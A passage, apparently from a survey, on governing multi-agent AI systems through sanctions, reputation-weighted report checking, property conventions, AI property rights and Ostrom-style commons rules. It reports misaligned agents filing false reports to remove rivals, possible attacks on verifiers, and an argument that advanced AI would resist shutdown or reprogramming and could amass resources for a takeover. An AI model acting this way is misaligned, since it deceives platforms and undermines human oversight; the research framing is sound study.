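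*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested sanctions in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then split 20 tokens between itself and its group's pot, which had a multiplier of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their names changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

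The researchers compared conventional models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini (high effort) only once.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
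| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

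Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado also found that reasoning models cooperated less across six games of cooperation and punishment. In its written explanations, o1-mini described free riding as the best strategy when nothing enforces cooperation.

It is less clear that reasoning itself was the cause, because the reasoning models in the table all came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than how long they reasoned. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the single high-effort run also had many free riders.

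The conventional models cooperated without punishing much. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama, but punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every language model rewarded more often than it punished.

Rewards can sustain cooperation, but they take more tokens than punishment. In a group of seven, an agent gains 20(1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens, by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. Spending six tokens on punishment would take 18 from that agent, which is more than it gained. To achieve the same with rewards, the group would have to give each of the six contributors 16 tokens, or 96 in total, every round. Unlike punishment, though, rewards don't reduce the group's total.

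Some models also punish the wrong agents. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, added a punishment stage to a four-player game between copies of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. The stage raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but slightly lowered those of the models at all six sizes tested. At three of those sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, though the largest model mostly punished low contributors. Teo considers it unsettled which agents the models tend to punish, partly because this changed with the wording of the instructions.

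### Managers and mediators

A designer can instead appoint one agent to punish and reward the others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a manager in each group of five the power to see every contribution and spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of their decisions without a manager and in all of them with one.

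But the managed groups could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%. A fairer test used groups of five different models that could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed something at least 99% of the time. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen Plus, which had contributed nothing on its own, but by only half a point in the group without Qwen. Managers therefore seem to help most when the group includes a persistent free rider. The exact figures are unreliable, since Gemini's rate without messages or a manager was 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same set-up.

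In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight arrangements in a market where 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered goods. An agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own, and the researchers added programs that always cheated from round 51. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points each when they could only talk. They earned 685 when they could also pay to punish one another, the worst result of the eight. The second worst, 852, came from a complaints system that charged 1 point to file a complaint and another 2 if it was false.

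Ng and Shen attribute the worst result to second-order free riding, and the second worst to agents' reluctance to pay the fee or risk the fine. Both explanations are doubtful. If agents had ignored the new options, they should have earned about as much as agents without them. Yet in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents that could only talk earned 318 points, compared with 206 for agents with complaints and 189 for agents with sanctions. The agents may have punished one another too much, or the extra options may have distracted them from trading. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the differences may also be partly due to chance.

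The best result, 1,556 points, came from a mediator, which was software that carried out a trade for both sides so that neither could cheat. Like other forms of regimentation, it cannot stop a seller from lying about its product. A platform may need agents to report one another to find such breaches.

### False reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when misaligned agents can file reports too. They built three environments in which agents competed for up to 15 rounds:

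- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post.
- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents met in pairs and answered the same request. Five simulated users chose the winner.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents took up to 100 fish each per round from a lake that started with 3,000. The fishery collapsed if the stock fell below 100.

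The agents received written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. They could report any other agent and give a reason. An agent earned nothing more after the platform removed it.

Half the agents in each run were misaligned. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt *fine-tuned* (further trained) a Qwen3 model on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with reporting. They fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference. In three other versions, they used prompts to make agents misaligned. The mildest prompt told agents to win at all costs, the second hinted at misusing reports, and the third told agents to misuse them. Running the four versions in three environments made 12 settings.

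The simplest mechanism removed an agent after a single report. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of the fine-tuned misaligned agents' reports were false, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they fine-tuned another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

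In the fishery, however, the fine-tuned misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because accurate reporting served the agents' own interests there. Marketing agents compete for a fixed number of votes, so removing any competitor leaves more votes for the rest. In the fishery, removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round saves ten times as many fish as removing one that takes 10, so even a selfish agent does best to report the overfishers.

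This is plausible, but overfishing was also easier to identify, because every agent could see how many fish the others had caught. Agents with misaligned prompts, by contrast, filed many false reports in the fishery too. Even the ones told only to win at all costs got most agents removed within three rounds.

Agents rarely reported anyone in early chatbot trials, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded them to consider both their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. This may have suggested to misaligned agents that a report could improve their ranking. But good agents got the same reminder, and the misuse also appeared in the marketing environment, which had no leaderboard.

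### Checking reports and reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. The simplest, called Naive, removes every reported agent. Another, called Checked, first uses a *verifier*, here a very small language model, to judge whether the target broke a rule. The verifier is given the target's public actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. This catches many false reports, but the platform has to run this check on every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

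Backfire removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This stops repeated false reporting, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse.

The last two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, use each agent's reporting record to decide which reports to check. An agent's reputation is

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + φ),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier confirmed and φ is a penalty for those it rejected. The starting values α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

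Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target. The platform then updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed and resets the score. A newcomer's reputation is high enough for one report to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record can trigger one only if it reports the target repeatedly or others report the same target.

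The mechanisms differ in how they calculate φ from the number of false reports, *f*. Take an agent with four valid reports and four false ones, and a penalty factor *k* of 3:

| Way of counting | φ | Reputation | Reports needed from agents with this record to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | *f* = 4 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | *kf* = 12 | 6/19 ≈ 0.32 | 3 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | *kf*(*f* + 1)/2 = 30 | 6/37 ≈ 0.16 | 5 |

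Under escalating penalties, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and the fourth as 12. Ye and Steinhardt use the asymmetric formula as a step in their argument for this design, but they did not test the formula as a separate mechanism.

An agent can protect its reputation by mixing valid reports with false ones. With symmetric counting, 100 of an agent's first 300 reports can be false without its reputation ever falling below a newcomer's, provided it files enough valid ones first. Asymmetric counting allows 42 false reports, and escalating penalties allow only 9. In the long run, an agent whose reports are half false has a reputation of 0.5 under symmetric counting, 0.25 under asymmetric counting, and close to zero under escalating penalties.

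Escalating penalties also push an honest agent's reputation towards zero if it keeps making occasional mistakes. If the verifier rejects one in ten of its reports, its reputation is 2/3 after 20 reports and about 0.36 after 100. In a long-running marketplace, the platform could end up giving less weight to the honest agents that report most. A 15-round experiment is too short for this to matter much. An operator could let old mistakes expire, but this would also help a patient abuser.

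Reducing an offender's influence may make heavier penalties unnecessary. In the simulations in *Deliberative Curation* (2026), no agent triggered the graduated sanctions, partly because the reputation system had already given offenders' contributions less weight.

### How the five mechanisms performed

A good mechanism removes agents that break the rules and keeps the rest. Ye and Steinhardt tracked both throughout each run and scored the result against random removal. A score of 1 is no better than random, and higher is better.

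| Mechanism | Lowest score in the 12 settings | Highest score | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

No mechanism was best in all 12 settings, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 and missed second place in the other by 0.01.

Backfire came first more often, always in settings where the prompts hinted at or demanded the misuse of reports. Agents with those prompts filed so many false reports that removing anyone who filed one caught them quickly. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt explain that it also removes good agents whenever they make a mistake or the verifier wrongly rejects their report. EscRepVote avoids this because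 a false report only lowers the reporter's reputation. An operator that knows it faces blatant abuse might therefore choose Backfire, but one that does not know what to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

The exact rankings are less certain than they appear in the table. In the marketing environment with fine-tuned agents, EscRepVote scored 2.76 across eight runs, but 3.40 across four runs in a separate test with the same penalty factor. This difference is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in that setting. EscRepVote's clear advantage over random in every setting matters more.

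Reputation also reduced the amount of text the verifier processed in 8 of the 12 settings. EscRepVote's verifier processed up to 37% less than Checked's, but in the worst case it processed 71% more. A platform could not count on less checking, but it would often get better decisions for a similar amount.

### Limits of the tests

Ye and Steinhardt divided agents into good and bad, with equal numbers of each. A real marketplace would also have careless agents, agents that break only some rules, and probably a smaller share of deliberate abusers. The scores also don't distinguish an agent that broke one rule once from one that broke a rule in every round. A language model made these judgements, and a more expensive model agreed with it on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment.

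A reporter could also try to mislead the verifier, which reads the reason written in each report. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the verifier directly, but they did not test this. A larger verifier might be harder to fool, though they chose a small one because checking many reports with a large model would cost too much.

The platform's only penalty was permanent removal, with no appeal. Temporary suspension or reduced visibility would do less harm to an agent penalized by mistake. The scores measure which agents the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal changed agents' behavior.

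The mechanisms also depend on agents choosing to report, and many breaches may go unreported. Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying a small bonus for reports that the verifier confirms, or requiring agents to review one another from time to time. Either would counter second-order free riding, but both could be abused in new ways. For example, if the bonus exceeded the penalty, two agents under the same owner could take turns committing and reporting minor breaches.

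Finally, no new agents joined during a run. On an open platform, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.16 could register again under another name and return to 2/3. Registering again would also undo a removal, so these sanctions work only if the platform can recognise a returning agent or its owner.

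## Property and resource rights among agents

A sanction works only on an agent that has something to lose, such as credits, access or a place in a queue. *Property* is the set of rules about who holds such things and what the holder may do with them. A simple model from biology shows how agents might respect one another's possessions without police or courts.

### Respect for possession without a state

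The biologist John Maynard Smith studied animal contests with the *Hawk-Dove game*. Two animals meet at a resource worth 2, such as a patch of food. A *hawk* fights for it, and a *dove* gives way if the other fights. When two hawks meet, one wins 2 and the other loses 4 from injury, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves share the resource.

| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
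| Fight | −1 | 2 |
| Yield | 0 | 1 |

Fighting scores higher than yielding when nearly everyone yields, but lower when nearly everyone fights. The population settles where animals fight half the time, because fighting (half of −1 plus half of 2) and yielding (half of 0 plus half of 1) then both average 0.5.

Now suppose that in each meeting one animal reaches the resource first and becomes its holder, and that each animal is the holder in half of its meetings. An animal that follows what biologists call the *bourgeois* strategy defends the resource if it is the holder and yields if it is the newcomer. Two such animals never fight. Each gets 2 as the holder and 0 as the newcomer, an average of 1.

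A lone hawk in this population gets 2 as the holder but −1 as the newcomer, because the holder fights back, so it averages 0.5. A lone dove also averages 0.5, since it gets 0 as the newcomer and 1 as the holder, when neither animal fights. Both do worse than the animals that follow the rule, which only the holder enforces.

The reverse rule, under which the newcomer fights and the holder yields, is equally stable. Its followers also average 1, and a lone hawk or dove among them again averages 0.5. A lone animal that defends what it holds and yields as a newcomer averages 0, getting −1 as the holder and 1 as the newcomer. In a mixture of the two rules, the one with more followers gives a higher average payoff, so respect for possession is a convention, like driving on the right.

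In practice, though, no animal would hold a resource long enough to use it under the reverse rule, because the animal that had just lost it would be the newcomer and could take it straight back. The game leaves this out because it treats each meeting separately.

David Hume argued in 1740 that property grows out of a convention in which each person gains by leaving others' goods alone as long as they do the same. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, used a model based on the Hawk-Dove game to explain the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. This makes owners fight harder to keep what they have, so a rule of respecting possession is easier to sustain. Gintis argues that many species recognise "natural" private property in the form of territory. One of his examples, quoted by Econlib (2013), is the speckled wood butterfly, whose territories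 are shafts of sunlight in the woods. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, also say there is a large body of experimental evidence from animals.

The convention of respecting possession can fail among AI agents if losing a fight does them little harm. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury takes away 1 instead of 4. Two hawks then average 0.5 each, more than the 0 they would get by yielding. A lone hawk among agents that respect possession averages 1.25, more than their 1, so the convention collapses. In general, it holds only if losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. Two coding agents that keep overwriting each other's files may both lose hours of work, so they have a reason to respect possession. An agent that requests a server someone else is using loses almost nothing if the request fails, so it may as well keep trying.

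### What artificial agents do

Experiments with learning agents have concentrated on trade. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could produce, consume and barter goods. The agents' production and prices shifted with supply and demand in the directions economics textbooks predict, and prices varied from place to place with the local abundance of goods. But changes to the rewards, the bartering actions or the agents' design could help or prevent these patterns. The environment supplied the bartering actions, so the agents had to learn when to trade and at what price, but not invent exchange itself. The result is therefore better evidence about how agents set prices than about whether they would refrain from taking each other's goods.

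A robot that works among people has to learn who owns what. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a robot that stores a probability for each possible owner of an object, together with rules about what it may do to owned objects. It can learn a rule from a single instruction or generalise from examples, and it updates the ownership probabilities when it seems to have broken a rule. Suppose it assigns a 20% probability to a mug being Ana's, and she objects when it throws the mug away. If she would object 90% of the time when a mug is hers and 5% of the time when it isn't, the probability that she owns it rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%.

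In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 language model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants in 42 ownership disputes. The models' answers were about as similar to people's (0.698) as people's were to one another's (0.700), on a scale where answers of 70–30 and 100–0 have a similarity of 0.70. The models' answers were more similar to one another (0.829), and the models divided ownership more evenly than people did.

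In one dispute about possession, someone uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People typically gave the later finder all 100 points. The models' answers clustered around either 70 or 40 points for the later finder. This difference could matter among agents, because the possession convention works only if both sides agree on who the holder is. An agent that thinks it owns 60% of a resource held by another may see nothing wrong with taking it.

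Models also gave later holders about 16 more points in scenarios where other people recognised them as the owners, while humans gave them about 4 fewer. If models act on similar judgements, an agent might strengthen a weak claim by getting others to vouch for it. But the scenarios differed in several details at once, and the task measured judgements, not how models act when they are trying to get something.

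There is little evidence about theft and territory among language-model agents. In the simulated city *Emergence World* (2026), agents earn credits by contributing to the city and can use a tool to steal them from one another, which the designers included to create moral dilemmas. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. Some left lasting messages ordering "all beings" to report to particular coordinates and threatening those that refused. In these messages, the agents claim authority over others more than ownership of land. A more direct test would be to have language-model agents play the Hawk-Dove game, vary the penalty for fighting and see whether agents that already hold a resource keep it.

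### Rights over digital resources

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights. The four that matter most here are the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, transfer it and earn from it. An agent may have some of these without the others. For example, a shopping agent with a $100 budget can pay a seller but cannot keep what it saves.

| Resource | Use | Exclude | Transfer | Earn |
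|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | Run jobs up to a limit | Only if the operator reserves the capacity | Only if the operator allows it | Sell unused hours, if transferable |
| File lock | Edit the file | Keep other writers out until release | Usually only by releasing it | Nothing |
| Credential, such as a password | Reach a service | Not the issuer or others with access | Easy to copy, often forbidden | Sell access, often forbidden |
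| Memory | Consult past records | Rarely the operator | Easy to copy | Sell information |
| Money in a wallet | Pay for things | Anyone without the signing key | Pay or give | Keep profits, if the principal agrees |

A file lock is the closest analogue to possession in the Hawk-Dove game. Many systems use *advisory* locks, which record who is editing a file but do not stop a program that ignores the record. Respecting an advisory lock is therefore a norm, while a *mandatory* lock is regimentation because the system blocks other writers.

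An agent's exclusive access to a shared resource needs a time limit. If an agent crashes while holding a lock on a file, no other agent can edit the file, so designers often make locks expire. But suppose a lock lasts ten minutes and its holder stalls for twelve. Another agent locks the file and edits it, then the first resumes and overwrites the new work as if it still held the lock. The storage software can prevent this by giving each new lock a higher number and rejecting any write made under an older one.

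Credentials and memories are harder to protect because agents can copy them. The victim of a stolen password still has it, so returning it achieves nothing, and the issuer has to cancel and replace it. But a thief who copies a wallet's signing key can deprive the owner of the money, because the payment ledger allows it to be spent only once.

None of these technical controls makes an agent the legal owner. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that agents have no legal status of their own and cannot use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors them. Even an agent that operates through a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

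### Budgets in a separate currency

An agent can manage a budget without owning it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving agents their own currency. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way and receives a payment in this currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. The researchers also consider auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget.

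A separate currency could also protect the human economy from a crash among agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading programs are thought to have triggered. But a completely separate economy would be useless, because an agent that books a hotel eventually has to pay in ordinary money. If people can buy the agent currency, wealthy users can give their agents more than an equal budget, and a crash can spread to the human economy through the exchange.

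Equal budgets would not guarantee equal results either. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so the same 100 credits would buy more for a user with a better agent, even with limits on conversion.

### Property in an agent's own name

Some proposals would let AI systems legally own property. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to make agents accountable. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a responsible person or firm, or it could give agents legal personhood, as it does corporations. An agent with personhood would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Anyone with a claim against the agent could then be paid from those assets, but only up to their value.

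*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company holds the money and computing power, and its human owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate to act in the company's name. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents. It has reason to choose them carefully, because an agent with different goals might waste or steal resources the manager needs. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and respond to fines.

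One objection is that such competition may reward agents for accumulating resources instead of serving people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably distinguish ordinary machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The machines in this model are not legal owners, so denying them property would not by itself solve the problem. But an agent that could keep and reinvest its earnings could reach the same outcome more easily, whereas the human owners of an A-corp at least have a claim on its profits.

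### Trade as an alternative to conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for AI property. It concerns future systems that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable work and have somewhat different goals from ours. Under current law, a company could shut down or reprogram such a system whenever it wanted a better one. The system would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to strike first.

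They illustrate this with payoffs in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A system might develop a vaccine in return for computing power, but without property rights, the system's owner could confiscate the payment. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, then 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. The two argue that a right not to be shut down would work less well on its own, because humans would give something up by granting it and so have a reason to withdraw it later, whereas trade benefits both sides.

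Even then, peace is not guaranteed, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Suppose each side has to choose at the outset between attacking and trading. The payoffs imply these limits:

| Number of exchanges | Value of trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
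| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

Just past the break-even point, trade therefore requires almost complete trust. It needs much less once the expected gains are larger.

The argument also depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be worth more, the discount must be below 0.06% per exchange. That is about 20% a year with one exchange a day, but about 3% with one a week. The discount must also include the chance that trade will stop.

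AI systems might stop trading with people if people have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system could do research worth 100 in an hour, or maintain its servers in half an hour. Maintaining the servers would cost it 50 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person 10 to do it, even if the person takes all day. But they concede that this fails if the person needs something, such as energy, that the system could put to better use.

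The most serious objection is that property could give an AI system the means to win a later conflict. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computing power and influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict is almost certain with systems strong enough to threaten humans but not to defeat them easily, so rights at worst delay it. They would also bar such systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, with loss of property as a penalty.

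This reply depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain, which follows from payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose to illustrate their argument. If developers can control such systems by other means, property adds a new danger. The penalties also have to work on a system that is getting richer and may be able to hide what it buys.

Salib and Goldstein would nevertheless rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, partly because doing so early would show that humans intend to cooperate. They expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. But a system that slowly bought up computing power and political influence might never give people such a clear reason to act.

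## Governing a shared resource

Private property suits things that a holder can keep others from using. A fishery is harder to divide because the fish move and any boat can reach them. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) classes fisheries, forests and groundwater as *common-pool resources*, which means that it is difficult to keep people from using them and that whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. A pool of computing time can also be a common-pool resource. If its operator sets no individual limits, any agent can draw on it, and the others cannot use the hours that agent takes.

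In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users would ruin any resource they held in common, because each user gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that Hardin was really describing a pasture open to everyone, with no rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests whose users had made their own rules, and some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. She identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share.

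### Ostrom's eight principles

The examples in this table imagine 30 agents with different owners sharing 1,000 hours of computing time a day.

| Principle | What it does | Example in the compute pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Stops outsiders from using up what members save | Only the 30 registered agents can submit jobs |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Ties what users take to the state of the resource and to what they contribute | Daily limits fall when servers fail |
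| 3. Collective choice | Lets the users whom the rules affect help to change them | Owners vote on the limits, directly or through their agents |
| 4. Monitoring | Makes overuse visible, through monitors who are users or answer to them | Every owner can see each agent's hours |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Corrects a first offence cheaply and makes repeated offences costly | A warning, then slower service, then suspension |
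| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | Settles disputes before they turn into retaliation | A reviewer rules within an hour on a miscounted job |
| 7. The right to organise | Keeps outside authorities from overturning the users' rules | The cloud provider leaves the limits alone |
| 8. Nested levels | Gives local problems to small groups and wider problems to larger ones | Each team runs its own pool within the company's |

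*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) argues that graduated sanctions cope with errors better than permanent retaliation does, though they look weaker. Under permanent retaliation, which game theorists often study, a single breach ends cooperation for good. Suppose a monitor checks five honest agents in each of 12 rounds and falsely accuses one in 5% of its checks. The chance that it makes no false accusations in all 60 checks is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Permanent retaliation would therefore almost certainly end cooperation that nobody had breached, while a mistaken warning would do little harm.

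An agent that keeps no memory between runs can't learn from a warning, so *Deliberative Curation* treats sanctions on such agents as a way to contain damage. Limiting how often an agent can act slows the damage whether or not the agent knows why it was limited. The paper's protocol also lets agents and their operators look up the rules and any sanctions in force.

### Talk, fines and agreements

Ostrom's fieldwork could not show which features made an institution last, because real communities differ in many ways. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) therefore tested the question in laboratory experiments. The title is a response to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

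Eight participants each divided tokens between a private investment, which always returned 5 per token, and a shared one. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared investment, each of those tokens returned 23 − *X*/4. The group earned the most when it put 36 tokens into the shared investment. Each of those tokens then returned 14, which is 9 more than the private investment, for a total gain of 36 × 9 = 324.

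But from that point, a participant who has put in the average 4.5 tokens gains about 7.6 by moving one more token into the shared investment, while the other seven together lose about 7.9. If everyone follows this incentive, each eventually puts in 8 tokens. The shared investment then holds 64 tokens, each returning 7, and the total gain falls to 64 × 2 = 128.

The researchers compared groups that could talk, groups that could pay to fine one another, and groups that could do both. Ostrom reports that isolated participants overharvested, and that letting them communicate reduced this and raised joint earnings, even though standard game theory predicts that talking makes no difference when promises aren't binding. Fines without discussion worked badly because participants used them so much that the costs consumed the benefit. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of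 fines came close to the best possible result. These findings support the third and fifth principles in combination, but give much less support to giving people only the power to punish.

### The principles as executable rules

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned the first six principles into rules that software can run. They designed the rules for systems such as energy and water networks, where decisions must be made too quickly for a human operator and no central controller can assume that everyone will cooperate. They consider it more important that such a system keeps working than that it divides resources perfectly.

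The rules are written in the *Event Calculus*, a logic that tracks which events make a fact start or stop being true. For example, when the agent in charge of allocation grants another agent 10 units, the fact "this agent may take 10 units" becomes true. If the agent takes 12, the fact "this agent has committed one offence" can become true, and another rule uses that fact to set the penalty.

The logic distinguishes what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what it has the *institutional power* to do. The agent in this example was able to take 12 units but was permitted only 10. It could not have raised its own allocation, because only the holder of the allocating role has that power.

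Pitt and colleagues also adopt Ostrom's three levels of rules. *Operational* rules govern everyday use, such as how much each agent may take. *Collective-choice* rules govern how members change the operational rules, and *constitutional* rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how. Higher-level rules are harder to change, so members can adjust daily limits often without revisiting who can vote.

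In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, the principles helped institutions to last longer and keep their members. Enforcing them also used resources, so the right amount of monitoring depended on how the members tended to behave. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution of this kind, but this holds at most for their simulated agents, whose behaviour they programmed themselves. Such agents do not argue over what a rule means or look for loopholes in it.

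### Language models at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. In its fishery, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each round the remaining fish double, up to that limit, and the agents can discuss what happened. From a full lake, they can take 50 tons a round, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 14 instead, the remaining 30 tons grow to only 60, which is not enough for each to take 14 again.

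The temptation to overfish resembles the temptation to free-ride in the public goods game. Once the group is overfishing, a ton left in the lake becomes two tons in the next round. If the five agents share those two tons equally, the agent that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons.

Only the most powerful models then available ever sustained the resource, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in fewer than 54% of its runs. Communication was critical to the successes. The weaker models often failed to work out how their catch would later affect the group, and they did better when prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This suggests that many of them failed more from poor foresight than from greed. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2025 replication, largely reproduced the finding that larger models do better and extended the tests to newer reasoning models.

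A cooperative group may still have no defence against an outsider. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy agent emptied the lake of fish within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the lake worked, improving results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

Returning the fish probably helps because it lets the lake refill. Suppose four members take 7 tons each and an outsider takes 60. The remaining 12 tons grow to only 24, which is less than the 28 the members need. If the group puts the 60 tons back, 72 remain and the lake refills completely. A monetary fine might deter the outsider next time, but it would not replace the missing fish.

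### Agents that write their own fishing laws

In these experiments, the researchers chose the institution. Earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), let agents form norms in ordinary language. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm had agents write their laws as Python programs, which the software could apply without translation.

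In Rehm's system, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents again share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. It can save any surplus, but if its catch and savings fall short, it starves and leaves the game for good.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law. A law can limit catches, penalise excess, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The software first runs the proposal on a copy of the game. If it finds a fault, such as creating resources out of nothing, it rejects the law and gives the author up to two chances to repair it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

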